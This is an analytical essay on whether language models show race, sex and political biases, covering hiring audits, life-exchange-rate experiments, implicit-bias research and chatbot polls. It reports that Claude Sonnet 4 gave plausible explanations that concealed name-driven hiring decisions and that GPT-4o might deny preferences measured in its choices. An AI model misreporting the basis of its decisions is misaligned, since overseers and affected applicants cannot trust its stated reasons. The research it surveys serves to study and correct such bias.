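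Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* put Stanley's question to 25 models and published their reasons. The poll is also undated, but it was online by June 2026 and includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released that February. Twenty-one of the 24 votes were "yes", including those of GPT-5, three Gemini models and two Grok models. The three "no" votes came from Llama 4 Scout, Nemotron Nano 12B and Qwen 3 30B. Llama 4 Scout voted "no" even though its answer described letting the apocalypse happen as "morally reprehensible". It had also given the lowest rating to every act in Bolzoni and Capraro's test, whether the victim was a man or a woman, so its vote may reflect a refusal to approve any wrongdoing rather than a special concern about gender.

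The contrast between the two tests suggests that models are more likely to say "yes" when they can explain their answers. The evidence is limited, because each model apparently voted once and the versions may have differed from those Stanley used. Opper also displays each vote above its explanation, so the models may not have reasoned before choosing.

Larger experiments confirm that the answer format matters. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared four models with human volunteers on moral dilemmas, and the models tended to answer "no" even when rewording a question reversed what "no" meant. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reported a gap between "yes" and "no" of 9.8 to 33.7 percentage points for the models and 4.6 for people. Dolan (2025) explained in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama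 3.1 had this tendency and the base version did not. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more likely to answer "no" whatever the subject, without involving any view about gender.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the causes by varying the question's wording, the order of the options and their labels over 1.35 million trials. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last. An instruction to answer "yes/no" would therefore bias it toward "no" in both ways. But this doesn't explain Stanley's results. The two Gemini models favored the first option, which would be "yes", and several newer GPT models favored the affirmative answer whatever the question proposed. The GPT models' tendency may also have added some "yes" votes to Opper's poll.

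Reasoning changed these effects but did not remove them. When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words, their decisions closely matched their numerical ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. A free answer is therefore a better, though imperfect, guide to a model's judgment than a one-word answer.

A one-word answer also doesn't show how close the decision was. If a model puts 55% of its probability on "no" and 45% on "yes", a program that always takes the likelier word will get "no" every time. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) measured the effect of keeping only the top answer in Jev, a model built to make quick decisions for other software. When each answer was weighted by its probability, Jev rated harassing a man to stop an apocalypse 1.69 points more acceptable than harassing a woman. The gap was 4.5 points when only Jev's top answers were counted.

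### Whether the answer matters

The best argument for taking the incident seriously is that the question is easy. People can argue over whether a chatbot's answer about taxes or policing is slanted, but almost nobody would defend letting billions of people die to avoid misgendering one. A chatbot that answers "no" therefore exposes a rule that might be hard to notice elsewhere. Musk predicted that Google would make the bias "less obvious" without removing it. GPT-5.5's ratings give this some support, since it nearly always rejected abusing a woman to prevent an apocalypse and usually accepted abusing a man. Models do better when they can explain themselves, but that doesn't help much because software increasingly acts on short answers that nobody reads. Havinga's six models all answer without writing out any reasoning, and all rated violence against a man as more acceptable than violence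 against a woman.

On the other side, nobody will ever have to choose between misgendering someone and a nuclear war, and Gizmodo called the question "a deeply dumb exercise". Most recent models also answer "yes" when they can give their reasons. Gemini's answer may reveal something about its values, but it didn't misstate a fact, so it is poor evidence for the order's broader claim that DEI makes models less truthful.

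For misgendering, the second argument is stronger. The "no" answer depends on the format and has become rare in answers with explanations, which fits an overcorrection better than a settled ranking of values. However, Opper's poll does show a more consistent lean. Of the 21 models that voted "yes", all but one also described misgendering as disrespectful, harmful or wrong, including both versions of Grok. Someone who rejects the idea of misgendering could reasonably call this a systematic bias, because it recurs across many developers. But the order's complaint is about treating the rule as absolute, which only three of the models did.

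## Race and sex in hiring decisions and life-or-death choices

The order's definition of DEI also includes discrimination by race or sex. A chatbot that won't draw white people treats races unequally but does little harm, whereas a model that screens job applications can keep someone from getting a job. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all the largest American companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Hiring is also easier to test than most of what chatbots do, because economists already had ways to detect discrimination by human employers.

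### How a résumé experiment works

In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with names common among white Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans.

The same experiment works on a language model as a paired-prompt test. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made up 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names. Fourteen models, each told to act as a hiring manager, read every application separately and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

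GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs, and those pairs reveal no preference. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the white-sounding name, and in 443 pairs only the one with the Black-sounding name. The gap between the two acceptance rates is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

A model with no preference would still split some pairs, but about equally in both directions. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether a split is too uneven to be chance. It calculates

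(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the numbers of pairs split each way. Chance alone produces a result above 3.84 only about one time in 20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the result is about 186. GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 model from OpenAI, accepted only the white-named applicant in 871 pairs and only the Black-named one in 904. Its result is 0.6, so chance easily explains the difference.

### Which way the models lean

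The table shows ten of the 14 models. Each gap is in percentage points and names the group the model favored.

| Model | Released | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 2.12, white | 1.92, men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | None reliable | 5.80, women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01, Black | 0.84, women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | None reliable | 0.53, women |
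| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04, Black | 2.12, women |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 0.40, Black | No figure given |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 1.04, Black | 0.63, women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | None reliable | None reliable |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 0.67, Black | 0.18, women |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60, Black | 0.67, women |

Nine of the 13 models released in 2024 or later favored Black names, and none favored white ones. For two of the nine, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap is no longer reliable after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the 12 models from the same period with figures for sex favored women. The lean is systematic, since it recurs in models from American and Chinese companies, but it is small. With a gap of one percentage point, a company that screened 1,000 matched pairs of applicants would interview about ten more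 Black applicants than white ones.

The order's definition of DEI, read literally, also covers GPT-3.5 Turbo, because favoring white men is discrimination by race and sex, though hardly anyone would call it DEI.

Gao and colleagues rely heavily on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model they tested from before 2024, when they describe their results as a reversal between generations of models. Another model from 2023 already showed the opposite bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision that a language model might be used to make. In some settings it favored women, non-binary people and non-white people, and it was less favorable to older people. The direction of bias in 2023 therefore depended on the model, and perhaps on the company.

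The result also depends on the type of model. Some recruiting software uses a text-matching model instead of a chatbot. The model turns the job description and each résumé into long lists of numbers, then ranks applicants by how close their numbers are to the job's. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that models of this type favored white-associated names. Developers train these models to recognize related texts rather than to hold polite conversations, so the models may reproduce associations between names and jobs that chatbots have partly unlearned. When David Rozado (2025) asked chatbots to choose between a man's and a woman's résumé, they chose the woman more often.

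### What changes when the employer describes itself

A real recruiter gives the software more than a job title. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the extra information matters. They used just over 100 real résumés from information technology workers and varied the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every request included one of four instructions against bias.

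In the simple version, the prompt contained little beyond the résumé and the instruction. The realistic version added the employer's name (Meta), the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table averages the gaps over the four instructions. Positive numbers favor Black applicants or women, and negative numbers favor white applicants or men.

| Model | Race, simple | Race, realistic | Sex, simple | Sex, realistic |
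|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

When given the information about Meta, Claude Sonnet 4 recommended interviews for 72% of Black-named applicants and 63% of white-named applicants with identical résumés. This nine-point gap would probably matter to a court.

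The diversity language on Meta's careers page doesn't seem to have caused the gaps. The page included phrases such as "from all backgrounds" and described the need for many different voices, which a model might take as a hint to prefer minorities. However, when Karvonen and Marks deleted the section with this language and kept the rest, the gaps stayed about the same size. They also found gaps in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir, but this is weaker evidence because those texts also contain a line or two about diverse views or backgrounds.

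Another possible reason is that the simple version was too easy to pass. Mistral Small accepted 87% of applicants in the simple version and 40% in the realistic one. A name can change only a close decision, and a model that accepts nearly everyone makes few close decisions. This can't be the whole explanation, because several of the models that Gao and colleagues tested accepted about half of all applicants and still had gaps of only around one point.

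Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer helped. With the Meta description, the racial gap was then between 0.2 and 3.8 points in the three commercial models tested, including the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when the request also said to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, the gap rose to between 4.6 and 7.7 points. Under one of the four instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of the women and 6.3% of the men.

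The written reasons never mentioned race or sex. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 received the same résumé under the names "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker". It raised the military background and dated formatting as concerns both times, but judged that Williams's long experience outweighed them and that they kept Baker out of the top tier. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so a manager who read only one would have no reason to suspect bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the name and found none where the explanation gave race or sex as a factor.

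### Which remedies worked

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues considerably reduced Claude 2.0's preferences by telling it that discrimination is illegal or asking it to think about how to avoid discriminating. Karvonen and Marks also found very small gaps with such instructions in simple tests, but no wording worked reliably in realistic ones. Mistral Small's racial gap was 4.1 points under an instruction that explicitly prohibited both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favoring them, compared with 14.4 points under a short reminder of the law. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap was larger under the explicit prohibition (10.8 points) than under the reminder (about 6).

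Employers could also remove the names, but a résumé contains other clues to race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in a college alumni network. Mistral Small's acceptance rate was 7.6 percentage points higher for applicants from two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, than for applicants from Georgetown and Emory. This gap is harder to interpret than one based on names because a college can suggest things other than race, such as prestige.

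The remedy that worked best changes the model's internal calculations. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to concepts such as race. Karvonen and Marks located the pattern for race by comparing a model's average numbers for texts about Black people and texts about white people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, which works as a scale on which any text can be placed. During screening, the researchers moved every text to the midpoint between the two averages, so applicants no longer differed along it. If texts about white people averaged 4 and texts about Black people averaged 10, every text would be moved to 7. They did the same for sex.

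In the Meta test, Mistral Small's racial gap fell from 11.6 points to 0.6 and now favored white applicants, while Gemma 3 12B's fell from 10.3 to 0.2. The edit also shrank the gap between the colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using different texts. This suggests that race, rather than prestige, caused much of the college gap.

The edit lowered the four models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It also made Gemma 3 12B more lenient, so that it accepted 67% of applicants in the Meta test instead of 54%, and an employer would have to readjust its standards. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which a company that rents GPT-4o or Claude doesn't have, so the company would depend on the developer to make the edit.

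### How researchers infer what a life is worth to a model

Critics of "woke AI" more often cite experiments on hypothetical choices, where the gaps are many times larger. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's choices form a consistent ranking. They gave models pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved from a terminal illness, and asked which the model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and presented each pair in both orders.

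From these answers, the team calculated an exchange rate between lives in three steps:

1. Each outcome gets a score, called its utility. The more often the model picks outcome x over outcome y, the further apart their scores. The probability of picking x is Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is how much the score varies, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. If the bottom of the fraction is 1 and the model picks x 84% of the time, the scores are 1 apart.
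2. For each group, the team fits a curve that relates the score to the number of people saved, N. The curve is U(N) = a ln N + b. The logarithm means that going from 10 people to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10.
3. The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers at which two groups' curves reach the same score.

Suppose that a is 1 for two groups, while b is 2.3 for the first group and 0 for the second. Saving one person from the first group then scores 2.3, and so does saving ten from the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. One life in the first group therefore counts as much as ten in the second, even if nobody asked the model to choose between exactly those numbers.

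When a is the same for both groups, the exchange rate equals e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. If the difference in b is 1 and a is 1, the rate is 2.7 to 1. If a is one third, the same difference in b gives a rate of 20 to 1. A low a means that the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices. A huge exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between groups, or from a mild preference combined with a low a.

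Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They noted that the model might deny any such preference if asked directly. Their published comparisons cover countries and religions but not race or sex.

### The reruns by race and sex

Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous writer, applied the method to newer models and added race and sex. Pirate Wires published the results in October 2025 under the headline "AI: White Lives Don't Matter". Most of the models gave less weight to white people and men than to other groups.

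By this calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness one eighth as much as saving a Black person and one eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 valued white people about one twentieth as much as people of other races, whom it treated almost equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 were similar to GPT-5. The ratios for sex were smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man about two thirds as much as a woman. GPT-5 Mini had an unusually strong preference, valuing a woman more than four times as much as a man. Grok 4 Fast valued everyone almost equally.

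Arctotherium argued that such preferences matter because millions of people, including judges and generals, use language models to make decisions. An analyst who drafted a military plan with a chatbot's help might unknowingly adopt the chatbot's preferences.

### Wording, answer order and the reply

The main objection is that the exchange rates depend on how the tester words the question. The original test had the model choose which of two states of the world it preferred, without making clear that choosing one group meant letting the other die. A model could take this to mean which piece of news would be more welcome. One critic reran the published code after rewording each option to state who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life, and from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life.

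Mazeika replied that the team had meant the question to compare states of the world, so a question with explicit deaths describes different states and could reasonably get different answers. The reply is coherent, but if the original question didn't ask the model to sacrifice one group for another, the answers can't show how many Americans it would sacrifice, which was the most alarming interpretation. Mazeika also accepted that a model has no single set of utilities. When the team let models reason before choosing, the exchange rates moved much closer to one to one.

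Answer order is another source of error. Some models pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for, which looks like evidence that they have no real preferences. Mazeika and colleagues have a good answer to this objection. They argue that a model does this when it is nearly indifferent. GPT-4o picked whichever came first when offered $3,000 or a car, but in both orders it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the team's calculated scores then predicted the models' other choices better.

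The team also tested whether its results held up under changes in wording. It translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, replaced the labels "A" and "B", and asked which option the model would "select" instead of "prefer". The scores from GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed closely correlated across these changes. But none of the changes removed the ambiguity about who dies. The ratio between two particular groups could also change a lot even if the correlation over many outcomes stayed high.

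The names used for groups also affect the results. In Arctotherium's rerun, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other category of immigrant and "illegal aliens" less than almost anyone, though both phrases describe the same people. The model was apparently reacting to their tone, and it may do the same with "white people", which is a reason not to treat the race figures as a settled valuation of lives.

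These results are better evidence of which groups the models favor than of how strongly they favor them. Grok 4 Fast treated the racial groups nearly equally, so the questions don't automatically produce a preference against white people. GPT-4o's preferences for atheists and for Japanese people shrank with the clearer wording but didn't reverse, although ratios as low as 1.4 may be noise. Bolzoni and Capraro, using different questions, also found that most of the models they tested protected women more than men. In quick forced choices, then, models from several companies seem to favor non-white people and women, but a ratio such as 20 to 1 is weak evidence of what any of them would do with a real decision and time to reason.

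### Whether DEI training is the cause

The order implies that efforts to make models fair have biased them. A researcher could test this by removing the instructions against bias and checking whether the preference for Black and female applicants disappears, or by comparing the results of a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same applications.

The existing evidence on instructions doesn't support the charge. Claude 2.0 favored women and non-white people when it had no instruction against discrimination, and adding one reduced the preference. Most of the recent models that Gao and colleagues tested favored Black names, though the request didn't mention bias. Such preferences can evidently arise without an instruction to be fair. Karvonen and Marks included such an instruction in every condition, so their experiment can't show what would have happened without one.

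Training is the remaining possible cause, but researchers favor different explanations of its role and haven't tested them. Gao and colleagues suggest that base models learn a preference for white names from their training text, and that fine-tuning first pushed models past neutral and later brought some of them back. OpenAI's models fit this account, with a gap of 2.12 points in favor of white names in 2023, 0.61 in favor of Black names in GPT-4o mini in 2024, and no reliable gap in GPT-5.4 mini. But OpenAI also changed its training text between those models, so the shifts can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

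Gao and colleagues also point out that the models' gaps for race and sex are correlated, as they would be if one kind of fine-tuning had caused both. But the correlation depends on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and is about zero among the other 12 models with both figures. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had the largest preference for women and no reliable preference by race, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names and only a modest one for women.

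Mazeika and colleagues suspect the training text instead, because models from different companies, trained on much of the same text, made more similar choices as they got larger. The hiring results for Chinese models are easier to explain this way. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had a larger gap in favor of Black names than any of the American models released since 2025, and an American company's diversity policy is unlikely to have directly caused that. But Chinese developers may have trained on the answers of American chatbots, so American fine-tuning could still be the origin.

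Fine-tuning can change such preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model played Americans with profiles drawn from census data. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly shrank. This shows that a developer could correct a lean it disliked, but it doesn't show that earlier fine-tuning caused the lean.

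None of these experiments compares a base model with its fine-tuned version on hiring or on choices between lives. Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, and the open models that Karvonen and Marks edited were also all fine-tuned. This work also contains no evidence that any company wanted the results. Arctotherium, a strong critic of the results, thought that only Grok's even treatment was deliberate and doubted that the other companies would endorse the exchange rates their models produced.

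Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model for the missing comparison between base and fine-tuned versions, because it had the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit and its base version is public. Tam has already compared the two versions on political statements. A base model may not answer the question, so a tester would have to compare the probabilities that each version assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word after each application. Even a clear difference would only point to fine-tuning in general. To test the effect of DEI content specifically, the tester would have to fine-tune two copies of the base model, one with examples about discrimination and diversity and one without, and then give both the same 24,024 pairs of applicants.

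## Answers about systemic racism, unconscious bias and gender identity

A tester can check whether a hiring model discriminates by changing a name and counting the decisions. Counting helps much less with the most disputed part of the order's definition of DEI, which includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism". Systemic racism is, roughly, the idea that institutions disadvantage racial minorities through their ordinary rules and habits, even where few people intend it. Unconscious bias, also called implicit bias, means judging people by associations one isn't aware of having. Both ideas lead to factual claims, several of which researchers have tested.

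### Four ways an answer can use a concept

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot why the company interviewed so few Black applicants last year. Unconscious bias could come into the answer in four ways.

| Use | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning | "Some companies offer training on unconscious bias." | Find out whether they do |
| Explaining | "Unconscious bias means judging people by associations you aren't aware of." | Compare it with researchers' definitions |
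| Reporting evidence | "Few studies have tested whether the training changes behavior." | Compare it with the research |
| Assuming | "Your managers' unconscious bias kept these applicants out, so start with training." | Look for evidence about these managers |

Someone who thinks unconscious bias is a worthless concept could still agree with every sentence except the last, which is true only if the bias is real and is the cause at a company the chatbot knows nothing about.

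Readers of the order disagree about which of these uses it targets. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the order as a ban on models that "incorporate or promote" the listed concepts. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* describes it more broadly, with DEI including even "discussion" of systemic racism.

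The order's text in the Federal Register supports a narrower reading, because the list of concepts appears in the section on the order's purpose, not among its formal definitions, and the neutrality principle is about manipulating responses, not discussing ideas. Explaining systemic racism to a user who asks is not manipulation, but treating it as established in the answer to an unrelated question might be. The order gives no test for telling the two apart, so a cautious developer might train a model to avoid the concepts altogether.

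Searching answers for the listed words would be easy but unreliable. It would flag an answer that criticized the idea of systemic racism and miss one that blamed every racial gap on discrimination without using the phrase.

### "Do Black applicants face discrimination in US hiring?"

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the largest experiment on this question. The three economists sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies. They chose up to 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county, so that one prejudiced local manager couldn't decide a company's result. Each job received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair.

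Within 30 days, employers had contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names. The exact gap was 2.1 percentage points. At those rates, an applicant with a Black name would need to send about 109 applications to get as many responses as an applicant with a white name would get from 100.

The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should produce about one false positive in a group that size. They found no clear sign that any of the 108 companies favored Black names.

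A truthful answer therefore begins with "yes". It should add that the average gap is modest, that a minority of companies cause much of it, and that it is far smaller than the one Bertrand and Mullainathan reported in 2004. The experiment measured only first contact for entry-level jobs at very large companies, so it doesn't show what happens with job offers, promotions or small employers. A model that left out the finding, or answered only that people disagree, would violate the order's truth-seeking principle. Language models have recently tended to favor Black names slightly, but that doesn't change the answer, because the question is about human employers.

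Whether the finding supports "systemic racism" depends on what the phrase means. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law uses "systemic discrimination" for cases with "a broad impact on an industry, profession, company or geographic location". The 23 companies plausibly meet that description. The wider theory of systemic racism makes claims about how institutions work, and an experiment with names can't show why recruiters acted as they did. A recruiter might dislike Black applicants, wrongly assume that they are less qualified, or not notice the preference. Companies that handled callbacks centrally had much smaller gaps, which suggests that institutions matter, but those companies may have differed in other ways too.

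So "Yes, large employers contact Black applicants less often" reports evidence. "Yes, because of systemic racism" adds an explanation that the experiment didn't test.

### "Does unconscious bias training work?"

Much of the research on unconscious bias relies on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the version about race, people sort faces and words by pressing one of two keys as fast as they can. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share a key with unpleasant ones. Another round reverses the pairing. People who are faster with the first pairing get a score that indicates an automatic preference for white people.

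The Implicit Association Test is a poor guide to any particular person's bias. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* notes that the same person can get quite different scores on different occasions, and that the test isn't suitable for labeling individuals as racist or sexist. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack (2021) found no evidence that the test measures anything unconscious, or that it usefully improves on predictions made from people's stated attitudes.

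The evidence for training is weak even if the test is sound. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* combined the results of experiments that tried to shift people's scores. Some procedures shifted them, but the effects on behavior were generally trivial, and the changes in scores didn't explain them. According to the University of Arkansas' *Research Examines Link Between Unconscious Bias and Its Effect on Behavior*, the analysis covered 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Forscher, who co-wrote it, said that barely any of the studies had tried to measure whether the effects lasted.

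Health care is a good place to look for better results from implicit bias training, because eight American states require it for medical professionals. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* (Hagiwara, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 77 studies. Only seven assigned people to training at random, and three of those found a significant change in attitudes or behavior. Five of the 77 measured how medical staff behaved afterwards, and none measured what happened to patients. Most of the courses lasted a single day, which leaves little time to practice new habits, so the results may not apply to longer courses.

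The IAT still has defenders. Greenwald argues that an effect too small to matter for one person can matter a great deal across a society. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* found that white Americans' IAT scores helped predict whether they supported a Black plaintiff who sued a company over her natural hairstyle, even after controlling for their stated attitudes. However, supporting a plaintiff in a survey is much more like stating an opinion than making a hiring decision.

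A truthful answer would be that training can change test scores, but there is little good evidence that it changes how people treat each other, and surprisingly few studies have tested this. Saying that it doesn't work would be slightly too strong. A chatbot that recommended the training to our manager as a proven remedy would be making the kind of claim criticized in the order, and would also violate the truth-seeking principle.

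These two answers are politically awkward for opposite sides, but they don't contradict each other. The gap that Kline and colleagues found would exist whether or not recruiters were aware of their preferences. A chatbot would be wrong to cite the gap as proof of unconscious bias, or to cite the weak results for training as proof that employers don't discriminate.

### Gender identity and the choice of words

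An answer about gender identity can favor one side before it states any fact, because many of the common terms are associated with one side or the other. The order uses the word "transgenderism", whose ending suggests a doctrine, like socialism, that people may reasonably reject. TechRepublic's summary of the same passage uses "the transgender community", which suggests a group of people, and rejecting a group of people sounds like prejudice. Neither term states anything false, but they could give readers very different ideas of what the order opposes.

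A chatbot has to choose between contested terms whenever a user asks about gender identity. Suppose a parent asks whether a student who was born male and identifies as a girl should play on the girls' soccer team. Calling the student "a transgender girl" makes keeping the student off the team seem to need a justification, while calling the student "a biological male" makes letting the student play seem to need one. Choosing "she" or "he" has the same effect, and pronouns are hard to avoid in an answer of any length.

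The chatbot could tell the parent which terms each side prefers, or describe the student's situation at greater length. Both help but make answers clumsy, and even "born male" is disputed, since many people would say "assigned male at birth". Copying the parent's terms is simpler and often polite, but two parents who asked the same question in different terms would then get answers that lean in different directions.

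Researchers can measure word choice to some extent. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* asks about each topic in five ways, from a wording charged with liberal assumptions to one charged with conservative ones. On immigration, for example, the questions range from "racist border militarization" to a country "being invaded". This tests how a model responds to slanted questions, whereas Rozado looks at the model's own vocabulary. He collected 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats in Congress use disproportionately and 1,000 that Republicans do, to compare AI-generated text with both lists. But a term can appear in an answer because of the topic rather than any political lean. "African Americans" is on the Democratic list, and an accurate answer about hiring discrimination might well contain it.

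Some questions about gender identity have factual answers. Kline and colleagues added gender-neutral pronouns to some of their job applications and membership in an LGBTQ club to others. They found no significant penalty for either, although these estimates were less precise than those for race. A model that had learned to report discrimination against every minority would misstate these results.

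### When truth-seeking and neutrality conflict

The order's two principles call for much the same answer when the evidence is mixed, because truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty. They conflict when the evidence strongly favors one side. In February 2024, for example, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini gave the neutral but absurd answer that it was up to each individual to decide.

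Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, uses this example in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) to argue that neutrality and truth are different. In his view, a model should state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming and set out the competing considerations when a question depends on values. He concedes that deciding when evidence is settled is enormously difficult. Many DEI questions also mix facts with values. Whether a hospital should pay for unconscious bias training depends on what the training achieves and on how much the hospital values showing staff that it takes prejudice seriously.

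The order makes the conflict harder to avoid because it calls DEI a dogma and lists the concepts in advance. If researchers confirm a claim associated with a listed concept, the truth-seeking principle requires a model to report it, but the neutrality principle could be read as forbidding the model to favor it. The hiring experiment is close to such a case. A sensible official would put truth-seeking first, but the order doesn't rank the two principles.

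Training could make the conflict worse. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Fulay and colleagues that models trained to be truthful tended to move somewhat to the left. If that is generally true, a developer who makes a model more truthful may also make it look less neutral.

Both principles plausibly require a model to give everyone the same facts. By this standard, a chatbot should give a Black user and a white user the same account of hiring discrimination. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, and repeated each request for 100 fictional users who together resembled the American population. The models scored between 0.67 and 0.91, with Grok 4 highest, on a scale where 1 means all the answers had the same meaning. The score doesn't measure truth, so a model that told everyone the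 same falsehood could still score very well.

### Contested theories or suppressed findings

Supporters of the order can argue that models present these concepts as settled when they are contested theories. Unconscious bias is their best example. State governments require training on it, employers buy the training, and a lot of text on the web treats the idea as established, so a model that learns from such text probably will too. If any racial gap counts as evidence of systemic racism, no finding could count against it, and a model that explains every gap this way isn't reasoning from evidence.

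Opponents reply that calling the concepts dogma makes models less likely to report real findings. Dunivin and colleagues argue that a model has no neutral default, because ignoring people's identities is also a choice with consequences. In their example, a model helps to assess a child's behavior. A child's sex affects how teachers and clinicians interpret the behavior, and how readily they consider autism or attention deficit disorder. A model that left sex out of the assessment could miss the same diagnoses that people already miss, while appearing objective.

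The items on the order's list differ too much for either side to be right about all of them. The order's opponents have the better case on hiring discrimination, where a large experiment supports the central claim, while its supporters have the better case on unconscious bias training, which institutions adopted well before the evidence justified it. The order's drafters chose terms that suited them, such as "transgenderism", and their critics did the same.

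### The Washington Post's test of six chatbots

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reported the shares that contained only left-leaning arguments:

| Chatbot | Only left-leaning arguments |
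|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya is a chatbot from Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises it as built on conservative principles. The Post's data contain 180 labels, covering six chatbots and 30 questions each. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on 24 of the 30 questions, and Gemini did so on two. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments once, and Gemini never did.

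On trans rights, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, which matched Musk's public position. The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had adjusted the model on that topic. That may be right, but one answer is weak evidence. The Decoder also doubted that "left" and "right" were suitable labels for every question, because the right-leaning position on some of them conflicts with scientific consensus.

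The Post had told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade level. A writer on the online forum LessWrong repeated the test under different conditions in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*. The table shows how often the answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
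| Same instructions, repeated | Similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
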